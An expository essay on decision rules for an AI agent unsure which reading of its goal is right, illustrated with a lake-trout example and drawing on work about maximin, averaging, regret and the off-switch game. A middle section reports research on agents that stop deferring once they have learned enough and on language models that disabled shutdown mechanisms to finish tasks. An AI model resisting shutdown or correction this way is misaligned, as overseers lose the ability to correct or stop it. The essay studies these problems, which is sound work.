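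Having more actions to choose from also helps. If each of 100 actions independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of passing all 50 readings, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 per cent. With 1,000 actions, it would be over 99 per cent. But the actions that pass may achieve little, since an action that affects no trout of any kind always passes.

A capable agent does not have to rely on chance, because it can design an action that avoids a particular veto. Suppose the lake agent could open the gate and also fence off a tributary for the native strain, for scores of 9, 7 and 1. Under the original three readings, the agreement rule would approve this plan and rank it above cleaning the gravel bed. The plan's average score is 7.4, which is 0.4 below opening the gate alone. The agreement rule may therefore lose much less value when the agent is good at finding compromises. But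 D would veto this plan too, because it adds trout.

### A small doubt that spreads

A similar problem arises in decisions under moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call it "infectious incomparability". They imagine someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing. This person gives the remaining 0.01 per cent of their confidence to a theory on which there is no fact about how one person's wellbeing compares with another's. On that theory, one option is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

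Suppose a person gives utilitarianism almost all of their confidence and a rival theory about 0.01%. They can either save a hundred lives or prevent someone else's headache. Utilitarianism gives these options scores of 1,000,000 and 1, but the rival theory doesn't rank them, so there are no scores from it to include in a weighted average. One proposal is to try every set of scores consistent with the rival theory, and to prefer an option only if it has the higher average under every set. But one permissible set gives preventing the headache a trillion and saving the lives 1. Preventing the headache then averages about 100 million, and saving the lives about 1 million. This one set prevents the person from concluding that saving the lives is the more appropriate choice, even though they almost entirely reject the rival theory.

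MacAskill and colleagues reply that nothing justifies putting those invented numbers on the same scale as utilitarianism's. They would first rescale the theories' scores to have equal variance, a measure of spread. The trillion then counts for no more than utilitarianism's million, and the 99.99 per cent credence determines the choice. They also consider this radical theory implausible. Milder theories, which leave only some pairs of options unranked, should cause much less trouble.

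This reply is persuasive for averaging, but it doesn't help the agreement rule. Dividing D's scores by a thousand leaves them negative, so D still vetoes both steps despite its low credence.

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties invoke the *precautionary principle*. A strong version, drawn up at a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions against threats of harm even when science hasn't fully established cause and effect. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) makes a related argument that such a principle is "literally paralyzing". Regulating an activity creates risks, and so does leaving it alone, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

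Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so making things worse than they are now seems worse than missing a benefit. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and overlook the side effects of regulation.

The agreement rule avoids forbidding everything only because it exempts the default. If every action, including waiting, had to score at least as high as all its alternatives under every reading, all three actions at the lake would fail, even without D. Waiting and the small step score lower than the large step under A, and the large step scores lowest under C.

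The philosopher Daniel Steel has perhaps the best answer to the charge of paralysis. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he builds each version of the precautionary principle from a harm condition, an evidence condition and a recommended precaution. A version is acceptable only if it does not also recommend against its own precaution, and it must favour cheaper precautions. For the lake agent, the evidence condition might be a minimum credence of 0.01, which would remove D's veto and let the agent clean the gravel bed again.

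Stephen Gardiner limits the principle in another way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes. He would apply maximin only when four conditions hold:

- The decision-makers have little or no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
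- The threats are realistic.

The lake agent does not clearly meet these conditions. It has rough credences, and under A it would give up eight hundred trout that count as much toward its goal as any others. The strongest argument for caution would be that losing the native strain is unacceptable, but in the table that loss counts as only four hundred fish.

Martin Peterson objects instead that the principle conflicts with other reasonable rules of choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, reviews the argument, which Peterson first published in 2006. One version of the principle requires a person to prefer the act less likely to cause a catastrophe, and to treat two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to cause one. Suppose two medicines are equally likely to kill a patient, but one is more likely to cure a patient who survives. This version treats the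 medicines as equally good, which conflicts with the rule that a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible, other things being equal.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, objects that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough, that one of his assumptions fails when people cannot compare the values at stake, and that he has not stated the principle adequately. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintains that he can answer each objection. Stewart then proves more general versions of Peterson's two theorems that allow for incomparable values and events of unknown likelihood. He grants that a defender of the principle might drop the requirement to treat equally risky acts as equal, but the second theorem concerns a version of the principle without that requirement.

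The objection about the two medicines does not apply to the agreement rule, which ranks one action above another if it does better under some reading and no worse under the rest. Maximin is more vulnerable to the objection because it treats two actions with the same worst score as equal, however much better one of them does under the other readings.

### Allowing any action that is not unanimously worse

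A permissive rule allows any action unless there is an alternative that every reading ranks above it. MacAskill and colleagues similarly call an option appropriate if no alternative is more appropriate. In a reply to Boyer-Kassem that Stewart quotes, Peterson tentatively suggests the related rule that if two options are incomparable and a person may choose one, they may also choose the other.

With the original three readings, the permissive rule excludes only waiting, because cleaning the gravel bed is better than waiting under all of them. This avoids paralysis but doesn't help the agent choose between the bed and the gate. The agent could open the gate without giving any weight to the native strain, perhaps only because its program lists that option first. As Stewart notes, a person can generally exclude fewer options when there is more uncertainty or indeterminacy. Once the agent adds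 reading D, waiting is no longer worse than cleaning the bed under every reading, so the permissive rule allows all three actions.

Peterson also acknowledges a worry that his suggested rule may expose people to *money pumps*, which are series of permitted trades that leave someone worse off by their own standards. This could happen in the lake example even with three readings. The agent could plan to clean the gravel bed, switch to opening the gate, and then switch to waiting. The rule permits each switch because neither the old plan nor the new one ranks above the other, but waiting scores lower than cleaning under A, B and C. Bewley's inertia assumption prevents this if the agent treats its current plan as the status quo. The agent then changes plans only when the new one scores at least as high under every reading, so no series of changes can leave it with a plan worse than its first.

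## Asking people when the goal is unclear

The lake agent could ask someone who may know which reading is right. If the fisheries office confirms reading A, the agent can open the gate without risking what matters, and if it confirms reading C, the agent should keep the gate shut. This *deference* can end paralysis, but it takes people's time, and it works only while people answer carefully and the agent has a reason to listen.

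### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch the robot off. The robot's aim is to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know how much utility, U, the action would bring. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for a utility of U.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the robot off.
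- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.

Suppose the person allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Waiting then beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first quantity is how much better waiting is than switching off, and the second is how much better it is than acting at once. Both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good. In the lake example, opening the gate at once scores 7.8 on average. Waiting for approval scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.2, which is 0.4 points higher, because the office would stop the agent if C were right.

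The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If lightning threw the switch, waiting would only add a random chance of losing a good action. People's decisions fall somewhere between perfectly informed and random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is almost certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

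When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's approval tracks U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person's interventions were random.

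As the agent grows more certain, it therefore takes less human error to make deferring not worthwhile. Suppose the fisheries office gives the wrong verdict on the gate with the same probability under every reading. With the original credences, waiting for the verdict is worthwhile only if that probability is below about 4.7 per cent. If further letters lower the agent's credence in C from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.44 per cent. An office that is wrong 2 per cent of the time would be worth obeying before the agent read those letters, but not afterwards. In the limiting case, a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

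A designer might try to preserve deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy observation of the person's preference. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually reduced the value it produced, and the value fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

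### When deferring is optimal

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance draws a utility that only the person knows. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this version models an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility. In their version, the person makes noisy choices between options, and the robot learns the utility function from those choices before deciding whether to defer. They obtain these conditions:

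| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot is certain** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| **Robot is uncertain** | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected utility is at least that of acting or doing nothing |

These conditions assume that asking has no downside. If it has any, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a person who never errs, and an uncertain one defers only when the expected benefit makes up for the downside. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred.

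They then consider a person who seems to make mistakes but is perfectly rational. An official at the fisheries office might care about both the total number of trout and the native strain, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. If the agent makes her choose, she may weigh the two slightly differently each time, approving the gate on Monday and refusing it on Thursday. An agent that assumes she has one utility function will treat this as error, and if it is also certain of that function, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually collect preference data through such forced choices, by making people pick the better of two answers.

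Their remedy is to let people reply that they can't rank the options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions. No alternative is then better than deferring to a rational person on every measure. This result is weaker than the one in the table, because the robot may be left with several options it can't rank, and then it takes no action. If the official replies that she can't choose between more trout and native trout, the lake agent still has no basis for choosing.

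She might be able to choose after more thought. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under fairly general conditions. They assume that people value an option now as much as they expect to after reflection, and that reflection might reveal a difference between two ways of carrying it out. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. The official might notice that the agent could open the gate and fence off a tributary for the native strain. Reflection takes longer than ticking a box, though, and the theorem does not account for that time.

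### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An uncertain agent might let people shut it down because they know more about the goal, but it may do better by staying on, learning what they know from their behaviour, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to obey them. An agent that foresees this already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

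A designer could try to limit how much the agent learns, but each way of doing so undermines the case for deferring to people. If people's actions reveal nothing about the right reading, the agent has no reason to expect those actions to serve it especially well. If people can do fairly well under every remaining reading at once, a capable agent can probably do better. And if no possible observation can show which reading is right, the agent will eventually average over the remaining readings and act as though it had a single fixed goal, which at the lake would mean opening the gate.

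This would do little harm if the agent's learning reliably led to the right reading, but the agent may make mistakes that it doesn't know to look for. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Asking people would help it choose the colour but wouldn't change the rest of its plan. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar objection by Ryan Carey, that an agent with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can resist correction even though it is uncertain about its goal. If the lake's founders meant something other than A, B or C, the agent would treat every protest as evidence for one of those three or as an official's mistake.

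Several replies stop trying to derive obedience from an agent's uncertainty about human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds in deference as a separate value that takes priority over the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach has the advantage of not requiring uncertainty about preferences. It also cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even well-aligned agents to resist shutdown.

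Benavoli and colleagues explain why obedience must take strict priority over the task. Suppose a robot earns a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. The bonus must exceed anything the robot could gain by finishing its tasks, and since the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, so the robot could no longer choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank actions first by obedience and use the task only to break ties, which means the robot would obey however sure it was of its goal.

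This answers the objection about full updating, provided that developers can instil the priority. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's instructions. *The Veto Variable* mentions another approach, suggested by Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown until obedience becomes stable.

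Strict priority can also make an agent too cautious. Benavoli and colleagues observe that a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction avoids this problem because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects. An instruction to ask whenever interpretations of the goal conflict is much broader, and an agent that gave it strict priority would ask even when little was at stake.

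### The price of a question

How much an agent would give up for an answer depends on its rule. Suppose the fisheries office will truthfully say which reading is right. The agent can then take the best action for that reading, which scores 10 under A, 8 under B and 1 under C. Asking might mean losing trout while the agent waits for a reply, with every hundred fish counted as one point.

| Rule | Measure | Without asking | With a free answer | Highest price |
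|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Average score | 7.8 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Maximin | Worst score | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the averaging rule, the answer changes what the agent does only if it is C. That answer has a probability of 0.1 and would improve the score by 5 points, so the agent will give up at most fifty fish to ask. Approval was worth slightly less in the off-switch game because a refusal there left the agent switched off, whereas here the agent can go on to clean the gravel bed.

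An agent that follows *minimax regret* minimises its largest shortfall from what would have been best under each reading. Without an answer, it opens the gate and risks falling 5 points short under C. If it gets the answer, its shortfall is only the fish it gives up in exchange, so it would give up as many as five hundred, even if its credence in C were one in a million.

A maximin agent would not give up any points for an answer, because doing so would lower the 1 point it already secures under C and, as with the letter about the native strain, no answer can raise it. If asking took no points, the agent would be indifferent. Maximin alone gives it a reason to ask only when an answer could improve the worst case.

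The agreement rule allows asking slightly more readily. It ranks asking above waiting if asking lowers the score by no more than 1 point, but it ranks asking above cleaning the gravel bed only if there is no deduction. If the agent also takes reading D seriously, its best possible score under D is 0, which it gets by waiting. Any deduction for asking would make that score negative, so the rule would reject asking as well as the actions, and the agent could not get the information that might end its paralysis.

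Averaging does not have this problem. London and Mohseni cite I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent's choice does not affect which state of the world is true, and it can fail for agents with imprecise probabilities.

Designers who want a worst-case planner to consult people therefore have to add a separate rule for asking. Cohen and Hutter add one that has their agent consult a mentor. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines a planner that can prepare for the worst case, as Rob does, with a fixed schedule of questions to a human. The program picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function.

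A question can reduce uncertainty without improving the decision, though. At the lake, a truthful yes or no to "Is A the right reading?" provides one bit of information but is worth nothing to an averaging agent, because it would open the gate after either answer. "Is C the right reading?" provides only about 0.47 bits but is worth the full 0.5 points to the same agent.

### What asking costs in use

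In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured when language-model agents should ask, using a benchmark in which an agent operates software tools for a simulated user. At 1,036 decision points, they tried each permitted kind of action: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or an irreversible one. They scored the results by whether the task succeeded, with penalties for interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions.

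Always asking ranked seventeenth out of 18 rules, below choosing at random and above only the rule of always making irreversible changes. Two published rules that Liu and colleagues adapted led to questions at most decision points and lengthened tasks by about half a turn on average.

Asking too rarely also lost value. The best of the 18 rules was a trained controller that asked the user on only 0.36 per cent of decisions. About 45 per cent of the value it lost compared with perfect choices came from points where asking was best. Making it ask more often did not help, because it could not identify when a question was needed. In 24 matched pairs of situations, the missing fact was in the software environment in one and known only to the user in the other. The controller favoured searching in every case.

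These results come from small models and a single simulated benchmark. When Liu and colleagues repeated the trials, the best action changed at nearly half the decision points they compared. The simulated user also had a definite answer to give, and the experimenters set the penalty for asking each question.

Real users get tired of answering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97 per cent of a coding agent's requests for permission to run commands, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It also reports that 62 per cent of all users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

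Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and the company published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check. Even so, the decline suggests that routine questions make people less attentive to later ones.

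If the fisheries office caught only 13.6 per cent of harmful gate openings, its approval would be worth about 0.05 points to the lake agent instead of 0.4. The agent would lose more than that if the office wrongly refused even 1 per cent of beneficial openings. Asking would also delay the agent and waste the officials' time.

People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans and 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Users must have rejected some of the plans because of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that they were reading the plans. An agent might therefore get better answers by asking about its whole plan for the lake than about each gravel bed.

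The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same test, and fatigue doesn't affect it. It is less reliable at judging what the user meant. In the earlier article, Anthropic describes testing it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

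## Averaging over the readings

When nobody can tell the lake agent which reading is right, it has to choose by itself. If it averaged over the readings, it would open the gate despite the risk to the native trout. The main argument for averaging is that cautious rules give up too much. The economist John Harsanyi made that argument against maximin in a dispute about social justice.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

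In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would occupy in it. He argues that they have reason to choose as maximin prescribes and protect the worst position. Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) objects that maximin leads to absurd decisions, because it requires turning down any gain, however large and likely, to avoid a small and unlikely loss. If the gate's score under A were ten million and the credence in C were one in a billion, maximin would still require cleaning the gravel bed. This can happen even when the outcome under C is not bad. If the gate scored 0.9 there, maximin would require giving up eight hundred trout under A to secure ten more under C.

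Rawls knew of this difficulty and gave an example. One option yields 0 in bad circumstances and n in good ones, while the other yields 1/n in bad circumstances and 1 in good ones. If n is 1,000, maximin selects the second option because it guarantees at least a thousandth of a point, even though this forgoes 999 points if circumstances are good. Averaging would select the second option only if the probability of good circumstances were below about one in a million.

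Rawls replied that maximin is generally a poor guide and suits only situations where probabilities are unreliable, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options carry unacceptable risks. These are, in effect, the first three of Gardiner's conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role. He also stressed that people choose the basic rules of their society once and cannot recover their losses later. The encyclopedia illustrates this by adapting his example so that someone needs 1/n to stay alive, and would therefore be sensible to take the guaranteed 1/n.

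But averaging can also lead to cautious choices in such cases if the scores reflect what is at stake. Suppose that extra trout beyond the first two hundred would hardly matter, so that the gate scores only 2.2 under A and 2.1 under B. Its average falls to 1.54, below the gravel bed's 1.9, so averaging now favours cleaning the bed. Averaging also favours the safe option when a possible loss is grave enough, as with the doctor's three drugs. The remaining reason for a separate rule is the lack of probabilities. Harsanyi's answer was to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. With equal credences and the original scores, the gate still has the higher average, 4.7 against 1.7.

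Part of the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi does not apply to readings of a goal. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that they disagreed about moral ideals as well as decision theory. The worst-off member of a society is a person with a claim to fair treatment, whereas reading C is a guess about what the lake's founders meant. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". Someone can therefore accept the fairness standard without thinking that the worst reading deserves special protection.

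### Armstrong's three kinds of variable

Stuart Armstrong applies the case for averaging to AI in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. The last word refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. Armstrong imagines an AI that knows every variable that might matter but not which ones do. He sorts the variables into three kinds:

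- **Tradeable variables** add to value roughly in proportion, so more of one makes up for less of another.
- **Necessary variables**, such as the existence of conscious minds, must stay positive for the tradeable ones to count at all.
- **Disastrous variables**, such as suffering, do rapidly growing damage as they fall below zero.

The AI has N₁, N₂ and N₃ candidates of the three kinds, and knows that n₁, n₂ and n₃ of them really matter. Each way of picking those gives one reading:

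U = (sum of the picked tradeable variables) × (1 if all the picked necessary variables are positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of e⁻ᵛ over the picked disastrous variables v)

If every pick is equally likely, each tradeable variable v adds (n₁/N₁) · v to the average and each disastrous one subtracts (n₃/N₃) · e⁻ᵛ. When one necessary candidate fails, the tradeable part is multiplied by 1 − n₂/N₂, because a fraction n₂/N₂ of the readings includes that candidate.

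Armstrong compares this average with a rule that scores each outcome by its lowest value under any reading. The two rules treat a single disastrous variable the same way, apart from a constant factor. Among the tradeable variables, the second rule counts only the n₁ lowest, so improving the others does not raise the score, even though a gain in one is supposed to make up for a loss in another.

Averaging over the readings and maximising the minimum differ most in how they treat necessary variables. Suppose there are a hundred candidates, only one of which is necessary, and the AI can double the tradeable total by letting one candidate fail. The average rises by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, so an averaging AI accepts. The minimum falls to zero, so an AI that maximises the minimum refuses, as though all hundred were necessary. Many people would also refuse a 1 per cent risk of losing everything,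 but that means they don't value the total in proportion to its size, and the utility function should reflect that.

The minimum does worst when one necessary candidate has already failed. If we ignore disastrous variables, the lowest score is then zero however large the tradeable total is, and the AI can raise it only by repairing the failed variable. It would let a total of one million, or any larger total, fall almost to nothing for a one-in-a-billion chance of a repair, so there is no limit to the value it might give up. An averaging AI would keep the million, since it counts in full under 99 per cent of the readings.

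This result depends on each reading's zero point. If the designer gives waiting a score of 0 under every reading, the trade scores about minus one million under each reading that does not include the failed variable. Maximin and the agreement rule then both reject the trade. Maximin still does not favor pursuing gains. Adding another million to the total would score 0 under the readings that include the failed variable, so maximin ranks it equally with waiting.

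### Putting the caution into the average

Armstrong concludes, though he says he has not fully proved it, that any good argument for a minimum rule can also be used to improve the average. A designer who finds a problem with averaging can ask how bad the problem is and what would be worth giving up to avoid it, and then adjust the utility functions or the credences.

A formula in Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues' *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) supports him. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Some train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the mean or the minimum. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low scores but pays a penalty for every shift. The resulting score for an action is

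−β · log(sum of credence × e^(−score/β))

The formula's result ranges from the minimum, as β approaches zero and the adversary can do anything, to the mean, when β is very large and the adversary can do almost nothing.

Ranking actions by this formula gives the same order as replacing each score r with −e^(−r/β) and then averaging. The replacement magnifies low scores, much as Armstrong's disastrous variables do. With β at 1, the gravel bed scores 1.84, waiting 0 and the gate −1.70, which is the same order as under maximin. If every reading has some credence, a small enough β reproduces maximin's order for any finite list of actions with different worst scores.

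So Armstrong is right that an average can be as cautious as a minimum, but it is less clear whether designers will choose the right amount of caution. He acknowledges that people may be too clever in trying to account for all their preferences, and that using the minimum could then be safer in practice, though he thinks averaging would probably be safer overall. The experimental evidence is mixed. Hahami and colleagues cite studies in which pessimistic rules reduced the exploitation of reward models, but also one in which the minimum could do worse than the mean.

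### Opponents and overrated actions

A comment under Armstrong's post describes a vehicle that must cross ground where an opponent has hidden landmines. The driver knows how many mines there are and that the opponent wants the vehicle to hit one, but can't predict where they are. The commenter suggests the driver should plan for the worst placement, since the opponent will have looked for it, and that this resembles the minimum rule more than the average.

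In a simple version there are two roads and one mine. A driver who thinks the mine is probably on the north road takes the south road, and an opponent who foresees this puts the mine there. If the driver tosses a coin instead, the risk is one half wherever the mine is. An averaging driver can also choose the coin toss by recognising that the probabilities depend on the plan, since the opponent will certainly mine a predictable route but has only even odds against a coin toss. This fits Armstrong's claim, but the averaging driver has to know that there is an opponent and how well the opponent can predict the route, while a driver who plans for the worst placement doesn't need to know either.

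Most ambiguous goals have no such opponent. Rawls compared his principles to those a person would choose if an enemy assigned their place in society, but he added that people should not assume such an enemy exists, because they should not reason from false premises. The lake's founders were not trying to defeat the agent. An opponent would matter if, for example, someone who wanted the gate open had forged some of the letters.

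An agent's own search can cause similar trouble without an opponent. Replying to earlier posts by Armstrong, Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong utility functions is just another slightly wrong utility function, and may break down in the same way when an agent optimises it hard. A reading's credence determines how much it counts against other readings, but doesn't guarantee that the outcome will satisfy it at all. If the true reading has less than half the credence, the action with the best average score may get the lowest possible score on that reading.

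Demski discusses an agent that is unsure whether its goal is to make paperclips or staples. Suppose it gives paperclips a credence of 0.51 and has material for a hundred objects of either kind. Making only paperclips yields an average of 51 objects of the right kind, and making fifty of each yields 50. An agent that maximises the average therefore makes only paperclips and runs a 49 per cent risk of complete failure, while an agent that follows maximin makes fifty of each.

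Armstrong answers that this happens only when value is roughly proportional to resources. If having none of the right object scored −50 instead of 0, making only paperclips would average 26.5, so the agent would make both. Demski agrees that further assumptions are needed, and expects plausible readings to overlap because they come from the same evidence, but doubts that this is enough. He would also have the agent correct estimates that have tended to be too high. This correction works for familiar kinds of action, but an agent has little experience of the extreme actions that a powerful search finds. He therefore sees promise in *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

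### Variables that nobody listed

Armstrong concedes that averaging fails when an important variable is missing from every reading. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. If an AI's objective includes only world GDP and human survival, no way of combining the two will account for happiness. The lake agent's readings all leave out otters, so both the average and the minimum leave them out too.

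Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective rises with only some of them. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could raise its objective further by taking resources from that attribute.

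Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that maximise a fixed reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe. In their example, a program that maintains the software for an energy grid needs skill to do serious harm, because the grid runs as before if the program does nothing, and random actions will probably not get a code change accepted. An average of several readings and the minimum that Armstrong considers are both fixed rewards, so this result does not favour either. It favours limiting what the agent can do, which Marklund and colleagues show can produce valuable outcomes as well as prevent catastrophe.

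Armstrong hopes instead that an AI could add variables as its power and knowledge grow. The result about fixed rewards doesn't rule this out, but the AI would have to recognise which variables were missing and put each one in the right category. If it treated a necessary variable as tradeable, it might sacrifice that variable for a larger total and leave nothing of value.

### Credences and a common scale

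Unlike maximin, averaging needs credences. Armstrong argues that rough ones will often do, because a mistake about how many variables matter only multiplies part of the average by a constant. If the AI underestimates by a factor of a thousand the chance that a variable matters, and a fall in that variable would be disastrous, it will let the variable fall too far. Because the penalty grows exponentially, the variable would fall about seven units further before the expected damage outweighed a given gain. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a unit represents.

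Maximin does not entirely avoid probabilities either. An agent that cleans the gravel bed makes the same choice as an averaging agent whose credence in C is above about 0.59. The complete class theorems, which *Complete Class* presents as a foundation for Bayesian reasoning, generalise this. Roughly, suppose an agent may randomise, and no other plan does at least as well as its own under every reading and better under some. Then an averaging agent with some set of credences would choose the same plan. A defender of averaging can therefore ask why the agent should act as if its credence in C were above about 0.59 when its evidence supports 0.1.

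Both rules compare scores across readings, but maximin requires only knowing which of two scores is lower. Averaging also requires knowing how large a gain under one reading is compared with a loss under another, and a reading with large enough stakes can dominate the average even if its credence is tiny. The lake table uses an equal rate, counting a fish the same under every reading, and it is unclear from the founders' letters whether that is right. Maximin recommends cleaning the gravel bed whatever the rate, and averaging would too if a fish under C were worth more than 12.8 times as much as one under A or B.

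## Three rules between the worst case and the average: regret, weighted extremes and smooth aversion

Averaging relies on the agent's credences, while maximin ignores the eight hundred trout that the lake agent gives up if reading A is right. Economists and decision theorists have proposed several rules between the two. One minimises regret, another weighs each action's worst score against its best, and a third averages the scores after giving extra weight to the low ones.

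An agent could avoid all such rules by settling on one reading of its goal, perhaps the simplest, and acting on it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues against a similar habit in science, picking the simplest theory that fits. He knows of no serious reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be true. Data and well-supported assumptions often narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value, however much data researchers collect. Econometricians call this *partial identification*. Manski recommends keeping the whole range and applying a decision rule to it. He also notes that medical researchers often recommend an existing treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one works equally well. The agreement rule gives its default action a similar advantage.

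### Minimising the largest regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, trace minimax regret, the rule of minimising the largest shortfall, to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Written out, the regret of action a under reading i is

R(a, i) = max over all actions b of Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(a)

At the lake, the largest regrets are 10 for waiting, 8 for cleaning the gravel bed and 5 for opening the gate, so the agent opens the gate. This guarantees, without using credences, that no other action would have done more than 5 points better, whichever of the three readings is right.

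Maximin marks an action down for a low score even when every alternative would have scored just as low, whereas regret counts only what a better choice could have gained. Regret also doesn't depend on where each reading sets its zero. Adding ten points to every score under C raises the scores of the best action and the chosen one equally, so regret stays the same. Moving the zero from waiting to the open gate reversed maximin's choice, but it does not change regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this property to analyse human preferences without choosing a baseline for the reward, though it works with ordinary regret rather than minimax regret.

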